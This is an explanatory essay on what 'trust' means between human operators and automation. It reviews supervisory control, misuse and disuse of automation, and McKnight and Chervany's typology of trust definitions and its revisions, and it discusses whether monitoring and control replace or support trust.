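# What "trust" means between people and machines: definitions, reliance and the allocation of control

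## Human supervisors, automatic controllers and the word "trust"

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. It concerns people who depend on automatic machinery that they can overrule. A typical case is a process plant operator who can switch a pump between automatic and manual control whenever she likes. On automatic, a controller reads the flow and adjusts the pump's speed, while on manual she sets the speed herself. A colleague who watches her for a shift reports that "she trusts the controller."

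That sentence could describe a belief (that the controller will keep the flow where it should be), a feeling (her ease in turning her attention elsewhere), a willingness (to leave the pump on automatic overnight) or an act (leaving the switch on automatic for eight hours, which is all the colleague has seen). These often occur together, but not always. An operator who thinks highly of the controller may still run the pump by hand to keep in practice, and one who thinks poorly of it may leave it on because a leak elsewhere needs both her hands. Researchers have used "trust" in all these ways, though in experiments they usually call the act of using a machine or following its output "reliance". The operator is the trustor, the party that trusts, and the controller is the trustee.

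### Supervisory control and the allocation of function

The operator's work is supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report, uses the term for starting, watching and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from the supervision of staff. A manager gives general instructions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. It repeatedly measures the process and acts on it on its own, while the person sets the target and corrects it from time to time.

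The supervisor's work has five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring includes making small corrections to the target, such as requesting a slightly higher flow. Intervening means breaking into the automatic loop, for instance by switching the pump to manual. The simplest example in the workshop report is an elevator operator who sees a late passenger and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing automatically.

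Allocation of function means deciding which tasks to give the computer and which to leave to the person. Early researchers treated this as the designer's decision. Their best-known guide appeared in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a National Research Council report by ten psychologists, including its editor, Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. The guide, which later researchers call Fitts's list, compares people with the machines of the day. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding fast, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and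 calculation, and doing many things at once.

A designer who treats the list as a rule gives each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. The National Research Council group was more cautious. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build, and they worried about the job automation would leave for people. People who watch a machine that rarely needs them grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, yet they can take over sensibly in an emergency only if they have been following the situation. The group concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. Morris Viteles, who chaired the supervising committee, expected some readers to dispute this. Engineers largely did the opposite, and monitoring machines is now a central part of the human supervisor's job.

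Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) collects the objections to the list. Critics found it too general, and most of the data needed to adapt it to a particular setting do not exist. It also assigns each function permanently, but a person who outperforms the machine in the morning may do worse after a long shift or under time pressure. Inagaki wants designers to ask who does what and when. An airliner's automation, for example, can steer the aircraft along its route and control its altitude. Pilots usually do both themselves at takeoff. In the climb they may keep the steering and hand over the altitude, in the cruise they often hand over both, and in the descent they may take back either one. None of the four possible fixed assignments of these two functions would be practical.

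When a person and a machine take turns at the same function in this way, they trade control. The engineer William Rouse, whose account Inagaki quotes, traced the idea of changing allocations to an Air Force project that began looking at artificial intelligence for cockpits in the 1970s. The pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action, and the researchers began to ask why a task should belong to only one of them. In some later designs the computer decides when to trade, but the pump operator makes that decision herself, so a researcher can record her choices and try to explain them.

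### Sheridan's suggestion

Trust entered the field as one such explanation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, credit the idea to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He argued in 1975, and again in the 1984 workshop report, that trust may mediate how people deal with automation, as it does how they deal with each other. "Mediate" here means that the operator acts on how trustworthy the controller seems to her, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

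Sheridan and Hennessy argued that an operator who does not trust a sound controller may spend much of her time checking it, and past some point she will prefer to do the task herself. By then, they add, she will be more efficient without the machine's help. To allocate tasks correctly, she needs an accurate picture of what the system can do. They expected newcomers to distrust an unfamiliar system, but they also knew of a contrary result from 1982, in which fairly inexperienced operators might hand a task to a computer algorithm even when readily available evidence showed that they were better and faster at it themselves.

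The workshop report left the meaning of the word open. It treats trust partly as statistical confidence in what part of the system will do, which is a belief. It also suggests that trust might be measured by whether an operator diagnoses situations as emergencies, which depends on much besides her opinion of the machine. Sheridan's list in *Automation* of what trust in a machine involves is similarly mixed, with the machine's reliability and robustness alongside the user's dependence on it.

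### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, where people leave to automation what it cannot handle, miss its failures or let it bias their decisions. The term does not imply bad intent. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with the system.

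Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for many hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the gains the controllers could have brought.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many of them to designers, who often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm that never misses a fault also sounds in one of every 100 hours without one. Despite the alarm's high accuracy, the operator hears about ten false alarms for each true one. If she starts to ignore it, she is right that most of its alarms are false, but she also loses its warning of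 real faults.

Both terms classify people's behavior by comparing it with what the machine can do, but the same behavior can have several causes, only some of which involve trust. Sheridan and Hennessy write that an operator may intervene too seldom because the system has always done well, because she cannot cope and wants to avoid responsibility, or because she forgets. She may intervene too often because the system has failed before, because she does not understand what it would do if left alone, or because she likes to be involved.

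A person can take over from a machine without any change in trust. Inagaki describes pilots who had prepared an automatic landing when the air traffic controller told them to land from the opposite direction because of strong winds. That runway had no equipment for automatic landings, so the pilots had to disengage the autopilot and fly by hand, over mountains and under time pressure. It would have been wrong to count their takeover as a sign of distrust.

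### From belief to behavior

Social psychologists had found the same gap between what people think and what they do. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and almost every restaurant and hotel served them courteously. He then wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and almost all who replied said no. In a 1937 classroom study, students' attitudes toward cheating barely correlated with how much they cheated when they scored their own tests.

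By 1969 there were dozens of such studies, and a review by the psychologist Allan Wicker found that correlations between attitudes and acts were rarely above .30. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is 9% for a correlation of .30.

Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, attribute the early failures to a mismatch in generality between the attitudes measured and the acts predicted. An attitude toward a broad object, such as an institution or an ethnic group, predicts a person's pattern of conduct over many occasions but is a poor predictor of single acts. To predict a single act, a researcher has to ask about that act. By the same reasoning, a questionnaire about automation in general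 should be a weak predictor of whether an operator puts a particular pump on automatic on a given morning.

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein had worked out the intermediate steps in the 1970s. In their theory, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior. The operator believes, for example, that the controller has held the flow steady all month. Her attitude is how favorably she regards running the pump on automatic, including how she feels about it. Her intention is to leave the pump on automatic after the break, and her behavior is how she sets the switch when the break ends. In the fuller versions of the theory, her intention also depends on what she thinks others expect of her and on how much control she believes she has over the act.

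Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. They use this chain to sort the rival definitions of the word and to argue against defining trust as an intention or an act. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect whether she uses it. A researcher who equates trust with use will attribute the effects of all these factors to trust.

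The chain from belief to behavior is a simplification, and Ajzen and colleagues acknowledge that behavior can also influence belief. A pump operator who never uses the controller, for example, gets little chance to find out that it has improved.

### Microworlds

To test any of this, a researcher needs to track an operator's opinions and actions while the quality of the machine changes in a known way, which working plants seldom allow. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a study of nuclear plant failures in which reconstructing the decisions in each event took nearly 120 hours of work, and the investigators had only four major events to study. Plants also differ in equipment, management and training, so a result from one may not hold in another. Full-scale simulators let researchers stage faults safely, but people new to them may need weeks of training before their data are useful.

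Many researchers use a microworld, a simplified version of a real system that keeps its essential elements and drops the complexities that would prevent experimental control. Several experiments on trust use a simulated pasteurization plant with a pump that participants can run by hand or leave to a controller. Participants need relatively little practice, and the experimenter can make the controller fail at a chosen moment, repeat the fault for every participant and log each change of setting.

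People running a scaled-down plant may not behave as operators do at work. Sheridan and Hennessy recommended such plants for building models of the supervisor, but warned against assuming that behavior in them matches behavior in the full system. They thought that only experienced operators show real supervisory behavior, and that people tend not to take a computer game seriously. Staging an emergency also changes it, because a participant may face the same failure several times in an afternoon, while an operator might face it once in a career.

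## McKnight and Chervany's survey of definitions and their six kinds of trust

An experimenter who logs every change of setting on a simulated pump still has to decide which of her measurements, if any, count as trust. Researchers who study trust between people face the same problem on a larger scale. In *The Meanings of Trust* (1996), Harrison McKnight and Norman Chervany of the University of Minnesota's school of management tried to organize those researchers' definitions. They wrote about people and organizations, including relationships between bosses and subordinates, patients and doctors, and business partners. They coded and compared a collection of texts rather than running an experiment.

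McKnight and Chervany wanted to make studies of trust comparable. Suppose one researcher finds that people with trusting personalities cooperate more, and another finds that people cooperate more where the law protects contracts. Both may report that trust leads to cooperation, but the second finding does not confirm the first, because the researchers measured different things. McKnight and Chervany call this homonymy, meaning that one label covers more than one construct (a concept defined closely enough to measure).

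### Sixty sources and eight types of concept

The survey covers 60 articles and books that define trust: 23 from psychology and social psychology, 19 from sociology, economics and political science, and 18 from management and communication. McKnight and Chervany sorted the definitions into eight types and counted a source under each type it used.

| Type of concept | What trust is, on this view | Sources |
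|---|---|---|
| Belief | A judgment about the other party | 27 |
| Expectancy | A judgment about the future | 23 |
| Behavior | An act, such as depending on someone | 20 |
| Feeling | Confidence or a sense of security | 19 |
| Intention | A choice or a willingness | 9 |
| Structural | A property of institutions or of the natural order | 7 |
| Dispositional | A trait of the trustor | 5 |
| Attitude | Whatever the author explicitly calls an attitude | 3 |

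The marks add up to 113 because 36 of the sixty sources define trust in more than one category. The average source uses 1.9.

Definitions of trust differ partly by discipline. Sociologists tend to locate trust in the setting. Susan Shapiro, for example, located it in assurances such as banking regulations, and Harold Garfinkel in the constancy of things like gravity. Some psychologists treat trust as a personality trait, while social psychologists more often treat it as something between particular people. Economists tend to treat it as a calculated choice.

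The counts are better evidence of the range of definitions than of how popular each one is. McKnight and Chervany chose works that other researchers cited or that took an unusual view of trust, and they left out works that borrowed someone else's definition. A widely adopted definition therefore counts once, the same as one that nobody else used. They later say that their constructs cover the more frequently used meanings of trust, but a sample chosen this way cannot establish that.

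Their coding rules also affect the counts. They classify "confidence" as a feeling, although they acknowledge that some authors used it to mean a judgment. Sheridan and Hennessy meant an estimate when they wrote about an operator's statistical confidence in a system, but this rule could place their definition among the feelings.

Thirty of the sixty sources name qualities that the trustor sees in the trustee. McKnight and Chervany sorted these one at a time, starting a new group whenever a quality fitted no existing one. They finished with sixteen groups and 80 entries, about 2.7 per source. Benevolence has the most entries with 14, followed by competence and goodwill with 10 each and honesty with 7. One group, shared understanding, has no entries from these sources and fits only a 1993 dissertation that McKnight and Chervany discuss separately.

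McKnight and Chervany attribute this variety to the situations that researchers study. Giffin, who wrote about trust in speech communication, included a speaker's dynamism and personal attraction. Gaines studied subordinates and their superiors, where the superior's benevolence was key. Some of the variety may also come from how McKnight and Chervany sorted the definitions. They report no second coder, so we don't know how often two readers would have agreed. Benevolence and goodwill are so close in meaning that another reader might have combined them into one group of 24 entries.

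### The grid

To map a definition fully, McKnight and Chervany ask what type of concept it takes trust to be and what it refers to. Their grid has the eight types of concept as columns and 25 referents as rows. Sixteen of the rows are the groups of qualities. The others are kinds of behavior, such as relying or committing, and objects of trust, such as a person, a thing or an obligation. A definition of trust as the belief that a colleague is honest goes where the belief column crosses the honesty row.

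McKnight and Chervany's worked example is *The Logic and Limits of Trust*, a 1983 book by the sociologist Bernard Barber. Barber had noticed that he never defined trust in his earlier work, so he looked the word up in *Webster's Third New International Dictionary*. He then wrote three definitions that roughly follow three of the dictionary's. Engineers later adapted his definitions to machines.

The first sense Barber took from Webster's is "assumed reliance on some person or thing", or a confident dependence on someone's or something's character, ability, strength or truth. He turned this into the expectation that people will perform their roles competently. His version leaves out things and reduces the four qualities to one. It also replaces the act of relying with an expectation, so the definition moves from the behavior column to the expectancy column, in the competence row.

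The second dictionary sense is dependence on something future or contingent. Barber recast it as the expectation that the natural order and the moral social order will persist, which McKnight and Chervany mark in the expectancy column, in the row for things. The third sense is a duty that one person places on another in faith or confidence. Barber recast it as the expectation that some people will put our interests above their own, which gets two marks in the expectancy column, one for obligation and one for morality. All four of Barber's marks are in the expectancy column, while those for Webster's are spread over many rows of the feeling and behavior columns.

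A precise definition limits how an author can use the word. Barber can no longer use "trust" for the act of relying on someone, or for reliance on a tool. The example also shows a weakness in the coding. In the table of sixty sources, McKnight and Chervany mark Barber's book as structural, as an expectancy and, secondarily, as a feeling, but in the grid they mark it only as an expectancy. This may be because the grid plots just the three quoted definitions, but readers who saw only one table would get a different idea of Barber's view depending on which one it was.

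They also plotted five definitions from the years just before their survey. Although all five rested on reviews of the literature, they overlapped in only six of the 18 grid cells they filled. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while McAllister separated trust based on emotion from trust based on judgment.

### What the dictionary counts measure

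McKnight and Chervany think that scientific terms should stay close to their everyday meanings. They argue that managers act on their own idea of trust and will not follow advice that uses the word differently. Scientists who studied love had already run into this problem, because they were studying something narrower than what their subjects meant by the word.

McKnight and Chervany counted the numbered definitions of "trust" in three large dictionaries to find out how broad the everyday word is. Random House has 24, Webster's 9 and the *Oxford English Dictionary* 18, for an average of 17. "Confidence" averages 9, "cooperation" and "predictable" have fewer than 4 each, and "love" averages 23. They conclude that trust is by nature a broad concept and should be defined broadly.

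These counts are weak evidence. Two dictionaries of the same language give 24 and 9 definitions of trust, so the number depends heavily on how editors divide an entry. Trust is also both a noun and a verb, while the entries for "confidence" and "cooperation" cover nouns only. McKnight and Chervany describe five noun senses of trust from Webster's, compared with six for "confidence", and of those five, the third concerns financial trusts and the fourth is archaic. In a note, they reply that the entries for trust are also more than twice as long as those for any of the three narrower words, but the verb and financial senses add to that length.

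Even a fair count of a word's dictionary senses can't establish whether those senses have anything in common. "Bank" has many senses, but lenders and riversides don't belong to a single broad concept. Plotting the senses of "trust" on the grid is more informative, because it shows that everyday English uses the word for acts of reliance and for feelings of assurance, both of which Barber's definitions leave out.

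### Six constructs

McKnight and Chervany chose six constructs from the grid because they considered them the most important and could link them as causes and effects. Three form a chain from belief through intention to behavior, modeled on Fishbein and Ajzen's theory. The other three feed into the chain.

Trusting beliefs are the extent to which a person believes, and feels confident in believing, that another person is trustworthy in the situation. A trustworthy person is able and willing to act in the trustor's best interests. The four most common trusting beliefs are that the other person is benevolent (cares about the trustor's welfare), honest (makes agreements in good faith, tells the truth and keeps promises), competent (can do what the trustor needs) and predictable (acts consistently enough for the trustor to forecast what they will do).

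These four beliefs cover 75 of the 80 attribute entries, or 93.8%: 34 for benevolence, 19 for honesty, 16 for competence and 6 for predictability. Such high coverage is unsurprising, since the categories are wide and McKnight and Chervany had already arrived at them in an earlier review of 79 works on trust. The division among the four depends on where they put ambiguous words. They file "reliability" and "dependability", which account for 11 entries, under honesty. Moving those entries to predictability would raise its count to 17 and reduce honesty's to 8. Predictability would be the natural category for these words when they describe machines, because an operator who calls a pump controller reliable means that it behaves consistently.

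Better support comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who independently sorted 23 works and arrived at ability, benevolence and integrity. They kept predictability separate from trust. McKnight and Chervany also compared their list with John Gabarro's interviews about how new company presidents and their subordinates came to trust each other. Integrity, motives, consistency and competence stood out in the interviews, and openness and discretion also came up. Gabarro's findings come from working life, but the check is only partly independent because his 1978 account is one of the thirty sources from which McKnight and Chervany took their attributes.

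Trusting beliefs support trusting intention, which is how far someone is willing to depend on another party in a given situation. The definition has five elements:

- Something bad could come of it. If there is no risk, there is nothing to trust anyone about.
- The trustor depends on the other party, and so gives that party some power over her.
- She feels secure about depending, rather than anxious. The English word goes back to the Old Norse *traust*, a feeling of security.
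- The willingness belongs to a particular situation. People trust a doctor to treat an illness, but not to fly an airliner.
- It does not rest on control over the other party.

The third element is hard to measure. McKnight and Chervany suggest asking people how willing they are to depend on someone, and then how secure they feel about that intention. But a person can be certain of her answer and still dread the outcome, so the second question may measure her certainty instead of her sense of security.

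Trusting intention supports trusting behavior, in which a person actually depends on the other party, voluntarily and with the same feeling of security, although it could turn out badly. McKnight and Chervany treat trusting behavior as something researchers infer from signs, such as sharing information openly, making informal agreements, handing over resources and giving up rules about how the other person should act. Some psychologists had called a player's choice not to betray a partner in certain laboratory games "trust", while others had called it "cooperation". On McKnight and Chervany's account, the choice is one of many signs of trusting behavior.

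This definition is stricter than what experimenters mean by reliance. The pump operator may leave the pump on automatic without feeling secure, because a leak needs both her hands, or without having a choice, because plant rules require it. Her reliance is not trusting behavior in either case. An experimenter using this definition therefore has to question the operator as well as watch her.

System trust is the belief that impersonal conditions favor success, not trust in a machine itself. These conditions are either structural assurances (safeguards such as regulations, contracts and guarantees) or situational normality (the appearance that everything is in its proper order). An operator with system trust may believe, for instance, that the plant has sound maintenance rules and that this is an ordinary shift, without having any opinion of the controller.

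McKnight and Chervany's example of structural assurance comes from NASA. On the day before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s disastrous launch in 1986, a NASA manager named Mulloy objected to adding cold weather to the launch commit criteria, the agency's conditions for allowing a launch. He pointed out that the existing criteria had always worked and that 24 launches had succeeded. Starbuck and Milliken, whose study of the disaster McKnight and Chervany quote, wrote that he spoke as if he had come to trust the criteria. The object of this trust was a procedure, though one that concerned a machine. The case also shows that system trust can be high when the safeguards are inadequate.

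System trust supports trusting intention directly. McKnight and Chervany hold that it does not support trusting beliefs about the other person, because it concerns the setting rather than anyone's character.

Dispositional trust is a consistent tendency to trust across many people and situations, and it can come from either of two assumptions. The first, belief in people, is the assumption that others are generally trustworthy, which supports trusting beliefs about anyone in particular. The second, a trusting stance, is the assumption that one will do better by trusting people whatever they are like. This supports trusting intention without changing one's beliefs about them.

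The last construct, the situational decision to trust, resembles a trusting stance but applies to only one kind of situation. A person decides to depend on whoever is involved each time that situation arises, because the likely gains outweigh the possible losses. This decision also supports trusting intention directly. McKnight and Chervany recommend it to managers, advising them to "trust until" they have reason to stop, taking small risks at the start of each new working relationship.

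McKnight and Chervany drew trusting beliefs as the largest box in their diagram to mark it as the main influence on intention. They had no data to support the sizes of the boxes or the arrows between them. They based the arrows on plausibility, Fishbein and Ajzen's general theory and a companion paper about new working relationships, and asked other researchers to test them.

### A patient and her doctor

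Suppose a woman with severe abdominal pain arrives at a hospital in a city she is visiting. She has never met the surgeon who examines her, and he advises an operation that night.

The patient generally thinks well of people, and this belief in people gives her some initial trusting belief that the surgeon means to help her. She knows that surgeons need licenses, and the ward looks as a ward should. This system trust makes her more willing to accept treatment. She may also have decided long ago to go along with whichever doctor is on duty in an emergency, which would be a situational decision to trust. As the surgeon explains the scan, she forms another trusting belief, that he knows what he is doing. She becomes willing to let him operate, knowing that operations can go wrong (trusting intention), and then signs the consent form and lets him do it (trusting behavior).

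Competence matters most of the four beliefs here. McKnight and Chervany point out that a patient does not typically care whether a doctor works for love or money, as long as the treatment is right. Benevolence becomes important when there is a choice of treatments and the doctor earns more from one of them. A single score for how much a patient trusts the surgeon would not show whether she was judging the surgeon's competence or benevolence.

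Now suppose she has no confidence in the surgeon, but he is the only one within a hundred miles and she will die without the operation. She signs the same form, but she lacks the belief and the feeling of security, and it is doubtful whether her choice is voluntary. The model allows for this because it does not count an act as trusting behavior on its outward signs alone.

The license is harder to fit into the 1996 model, where it can make the patient more willing to depend on the surgeon but cannot raise her opinion of his competence. Yet a patient who knows that the licensing board examines surgeons has good reason to think this one can operate. McKnight and Chervany separated beliefs about settings so sharply from beliefs about people that they left out an obvious way the first can influence the second. They partly restored this link in later versions.

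### Why attitudes are missing

Fishbein and Ajzen's theory places attitudes between beliefs and intentions. McKnight and Chervany leave attitudes out because, they say, trust researchers seldom use the term and attitudes have predicted less well than beliefs and intentions.

The first reason stems largely from their coding rule, which counts a definition under attitude only if its author explicitly calls trust an attitude. A definition that describes a favorable feeling toward someone without using the word "attitude" goes under feeling. They also applied the rule unevenly. They quote the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson's description of basic trust as "a pervasive attitude toward oneself and the world", but file it under disposition. In the Webster's entry they use for the comparison with Barber, trust also "implies an assured attitude toward another".

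To support the second reason, McKnight and Chervany cite a 1989 study by Fred Davis of why people use information systems. Belief that a system was useful predicted the intention to use it, and that intention predicted actual use. The study covers software adoption, and they offer no comparable result for trust between people.

McKnight and Chervany don't list feelings as a separate kind of trust, but they include them in two of their constructs. Trusting beliefs include confidence in the belief, and trusting intention includes felt security. Together, these constructs cover most of the attitude that Lee and See call trust. However, if a fault makes an operator uneasy about a controller whose abilities she rates as highly as before, a single score for trusting beliefs will mix her unchanged judgment with her new unease. Measuring trust as one attitude with one question would have the same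 problem.

### A definition or a filing system

McKnight and Chervany distinguish their grid, which is a classification system, from their six constructs, which are a set of definitions with stated relations between them. They do not define trust itself.

The grid is a way of classifying definitions. Almost any definition fits somewhere in it, so no definition can count as evidence against it. It helps readers see that two studies with "trust" in their titles may be about entirely different things. Anyone pooling the results of experiments could use it to avoid averaging measures of a feeling with measures of an act.

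The six constructs go further, since each is defined precisely enough for someone to get it wrong. But it is not clear why all six are kinds of trust. Kinds of a thing usually share a feature, and the best candidate here is dependence, which appears in trusting intention, trusting behavior and the situational decision. However, believing that someone is honest does not involve depending on him, and neither does believing that contract law works. The six are connected mainly because some of them cause others, and a cause need not be the same kind of thing as its effect.

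McKnight and Chervany agree with Mayer, Davis and Schoorman that researchers had confused trust with its causes and consequences. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman responded by using the word only for the willingness to be vulnerable. Perceptions of the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity help to produce this willingness, which leads to risk taking. McKnight and Chervany instead used "trust" for the perceptions, the willingness and the risk taking, adding an adjective or a noun to the word in each case.

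Either solution works if everyone follows it. Reserving the word for willingness is simpler, but it conflicts with the usage of the many researchers who call the belief or the act "trust". The six labels avoid that conflict but make sentences longer, so authors are tempted to shorten them to "trust" again. The labels are useful because they separate the choice of what to call "trust" from questions that experiments can answer, such as whether trusting beliefs predict trusting behavior, and how strongly.

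More than a decade after the survey, the political scientist Paul Bauer still found a vast number of definitions of trust, many of them elusive and ambiguous. He cited McKnight and Chervany among the scholars who had complained about this.

### The versions of 2000 and 2001

McKnight and Chervany revised the list several times, usually with the customers of information systems or online shops in mind. *What is Trust?* (2000) enlarged the survey to 65 sources and reduced the six constructs to four.

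| 1996 | 2000 |
|---|---|
| Trusting beliefs | Kept, with honesty renamed integrity |
| Trusting intention | Kept, and divided into willingness to depend and the subjective probability of depending |
| Trusting behavior | Dropped |
| System trust | Renamed institution-based trust |
| Dispositional trust | Renamed disposition to trust, with belief in people now called faith in humanity |
| Situational decision to trust | Absent |

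McKnight and Chervany dropped trusting behavior because its instances already had names, such as cooperation, information sharing and risk taking. They also dropped the situational decision, without explaining why. The four beliefs now covered 91.8% of the attribute entries, slightly less than before. They filed reliability under integrity rather than predictability because the writers they had read used "reliability" to express approval, and they wanted predictability to be neutral, so that a person could be predictably bad.

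McKnight and Chervany combined attitude and belief into one construct with an emotional and a cognitive side. In the new grid, feelings and confidence count as attitudes, and the attitude column has more than two dozen entries. So attitudes were rare in 1996 largely because of how the definitions were labeled.

One of their additions, the subjective probability of depending, loosens the definition of trusting intention. It is a person's forecast that she will depend on someone, which is different from being willing to. An operator might say there is a 100% chance that she will leave the pump on automatic tomorrow because her supervisor insists on it. McKnight and Chervany guard against this by requiring a feeling of security for trusting intention as a whole, but a questionnaire that asked only for the forecast would not show whether she felt secure.

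McKnight and Chervany compare the subdivisions with the classification of animals, in which cows and elephants are both mammals because they have hair, bear live young and produce milk. The comparison suits willingness to depend and the probability of depending, which they present as two forms of trusting intention. They do not extend it to the four main constructs, or name a shared feature that would make all four count as trust.

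McKnight and Chervany also illustrate situational normality more clearly, using one of Garfinkel's experiments from the early 1960s. A man mentioned that he had had a flat tire on the way to work. When the experimenter asked what he meant by a flat tire, the man became hostile and called the question crazy. Nothing suggested that the experimenter was incompetent or dishonest, but the conversation had stopped being normal, and trust between them broke down. McKnight and Chervany now thought that situational normality probably affects trusting beliefs as well as trusting intention, so that the setting can influence what someone believes about the other person, an effect the 1996 model had ruled out.

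The journal version, *What Trust Means in E-Commerce Customer Relationships* (McKnight and Chervany, 2001), keeps the four constructs and ties them to what online customers do. It proposes that a seller's efforts to influence customers work partly by changing their trusting beliefs and intentions. *Trust and distrust definitions* (McKnight and Chervany, 2001), a chapter from the same year, returns behavior to the list as "trust-related behavior". It also gives each construct an opposite, such as distrusting beliefs for trusting beliefs.

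McKnight and Chervany (2001) make their fullest case for treating distrust separately from trust in a conference paper, *While Trust is Cool and Collected, Distrust is Fiery and Frenzied*. They argue that a shopper who has never heard of an online store has little trust in it but need not suspect it of anything. If suspicion keeps customers away, evidence of the store's good qualities may not bring them back. They add that people can trust and distrust the same party at once, as politicians and journalists do with each other, and that questionnaire items about trust tend to cluster separately from items about distrust.

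The distinction between having no opinion and having a bad one is sound, and it applies equally to an operator on her first day with a new controller. The clusters of questionnaire items are weaker support. On one of the questionnaires McKnight and Chervany cite, the items in one cluster were worded positively and those in the other negatively, and people may respond differently to the wording. Dictionaries don't settle the matter either, since one that they quote defines distrust as the absence of trust and also gives suspicion as a synonym.

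None of these versions is about trust in machines, although the 2000 paper comes close. McKnight and Chervany write that the definitions of trusting beliefs and trusting intention could be adapted to trust in a thing, with some losses. They note that a person may believe the economy is predictable, but it is hard to picture an economy with integrity. More of the four beliefs apply to a pump controller, since an operator can judge whether it can hold the flow steady and whether it behaves the same way each time. Benevolence and honesty have no obvious counterpart in a controller. In the 1996 survey, those two categories account for 53 of the 80 qualities that researchers had named when explaining what it means to trust someone. McKnight later worked on separate scales for trust in technology.

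## Whether control replaces trust or supports it

McKnight and Chervany do not count willingness to depend on another party as trusting intention if it rests on control over that party. If they are right, an operator does not trust an automatic controller that she watches closely because she doubts it, however long she leaves it running. Other researchers hold that monitoring and penalties can support trust. The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means, and "control" is also ambiguous.

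### Two senses of "control"

In management research, control is an effort to direct other people. McKnight and Chervany define it as trying to ensure a desired outcome by influencing someone. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations*, list its usual means as rules, norms, procedures, incentives and enforcement. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema (2007), in *Trust and Control Interrelations*, call monitoring a critical element of formal control because it lets people find out whether anyone has broken the agreed rules.

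Engineers use "control" to mean keeping a quantity in a process, such as a flow, near its target, whether automatically or by hand.

An operator who switches the pump to manual controls the process herself and has stopped using the automatic controller, so she is not managing it. She is like a supervisor who sends an employee home and does the job herself, whereas a supervisor who installs a camera still needs the employee to do the work. If an experiment found that people take manual control of machines they distrust, it would show that distrust makes people stop delegating, but not that monitoring takes the place of trust.

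Few of the methods a manager uses to control employees work on a pump controller, because the threat of dismissal and the promise of a bonus have no effect on it. The operator can monitor it, change its settings, set an alarm and take over from it.

### The supervisor and the camera

McKnight and Chervany base their argument on the political scientist William Riker's remark that a person with power over others need not trust them to do what he wants, because he can coerce them. They define power as the potential to influence someone, and control as the use of that potential.

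McKnight and Chervany give the example of a supervisor who monitors an employee by video camera. She depends on the camera for assurance that the employee will behave properly. They argue that she is therefore not willing to depend on the employee himself, so she has no trusting intention toward him. Other researchers had described "deterrence-based trust", which rests on sanctions and rewards. McKnight and Chervany conclude that this is a form of control and should not count as trust. Control can then substitute for trust, since the supervisor can get assurance without trusting the employee.

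The weak step in the argument is inferring that a supervisor who depends on the camera is unwilling to depend on the employee, since people can depend on two things at once. She may get most of her assurance from the employee's good record and a little from the camera, or she may use the camera only because the company's insurer requires it. McKnight and Chervany allow for some of this when they write that a trustor must not "significantly" depend on control mechanisms, but they do not say how much is significant.

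The argument also fits poorly with their view that system trust, such as a belief in contracts, makes people more willing to depend on each other. A contract protects a buyer largely because a court can make the seller pay for breaking it, which is a sanction. McKnight and Chervany don't explain why the threat of a lawsuit supports trust while the threat of dismissal replaces it. A buyer who reassures herself by planning to sue is using power over the seller much as the supervisor uses it over the worker, which weakens the possible reply that the courts are an impersonal background while the supervisor runs the camera herself.

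### Willingness to be vulnerable

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) also separates trust from control, but in a different way. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first party, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

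The last phrase concerns what the trustor is able to do. Under this definition, a supervisor with a camera can trust an employee if she would be willing to be vulnerable to him without it. McKnight and Chervany look instead at what her assurance rests on now. The two tests usually agree, but they differ if a supervisor has always relied on the camera without thinking about it and finds that she doesn't mind when it breaks. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's test implies that she was willing all along, while McKnight and Chervany's implies that she had no trusting intention until the camera broke.

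Mayer and colleagues argue that cooperation is poor evidence of trust because people can cooperate without making themselves vulnerable. If a powerful manager would punish a colleague for harming an employee's interests, she may work smoothly with him even though she distrusts him. She seems to trust him, but she is taking little risk. They also quote the sociologist Diego Gambetta's warning that coercion can be self-defeating because it may secure cooperation in particular acts while making betrayal more likely in others.

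They separate trust from predictability for a similar reason. A boss who always punishes people for bringing him bad news is predictable, but his staff hide bad news from him. A person may also be predictable only because strong controls constrain him, and others may then be unwilling to be vulnerable to him once the controls are gone.

This argument applies less well to machines. The boss is predictable but untrustworthy because he consistently puts his own interests first. A pump controller has no interests, so if it predictably holds the flow on target, the operator need not worry about a selfish motive. She would still be right not to depend on one that predictably lets the flow drop whenever the supply pressure falls.

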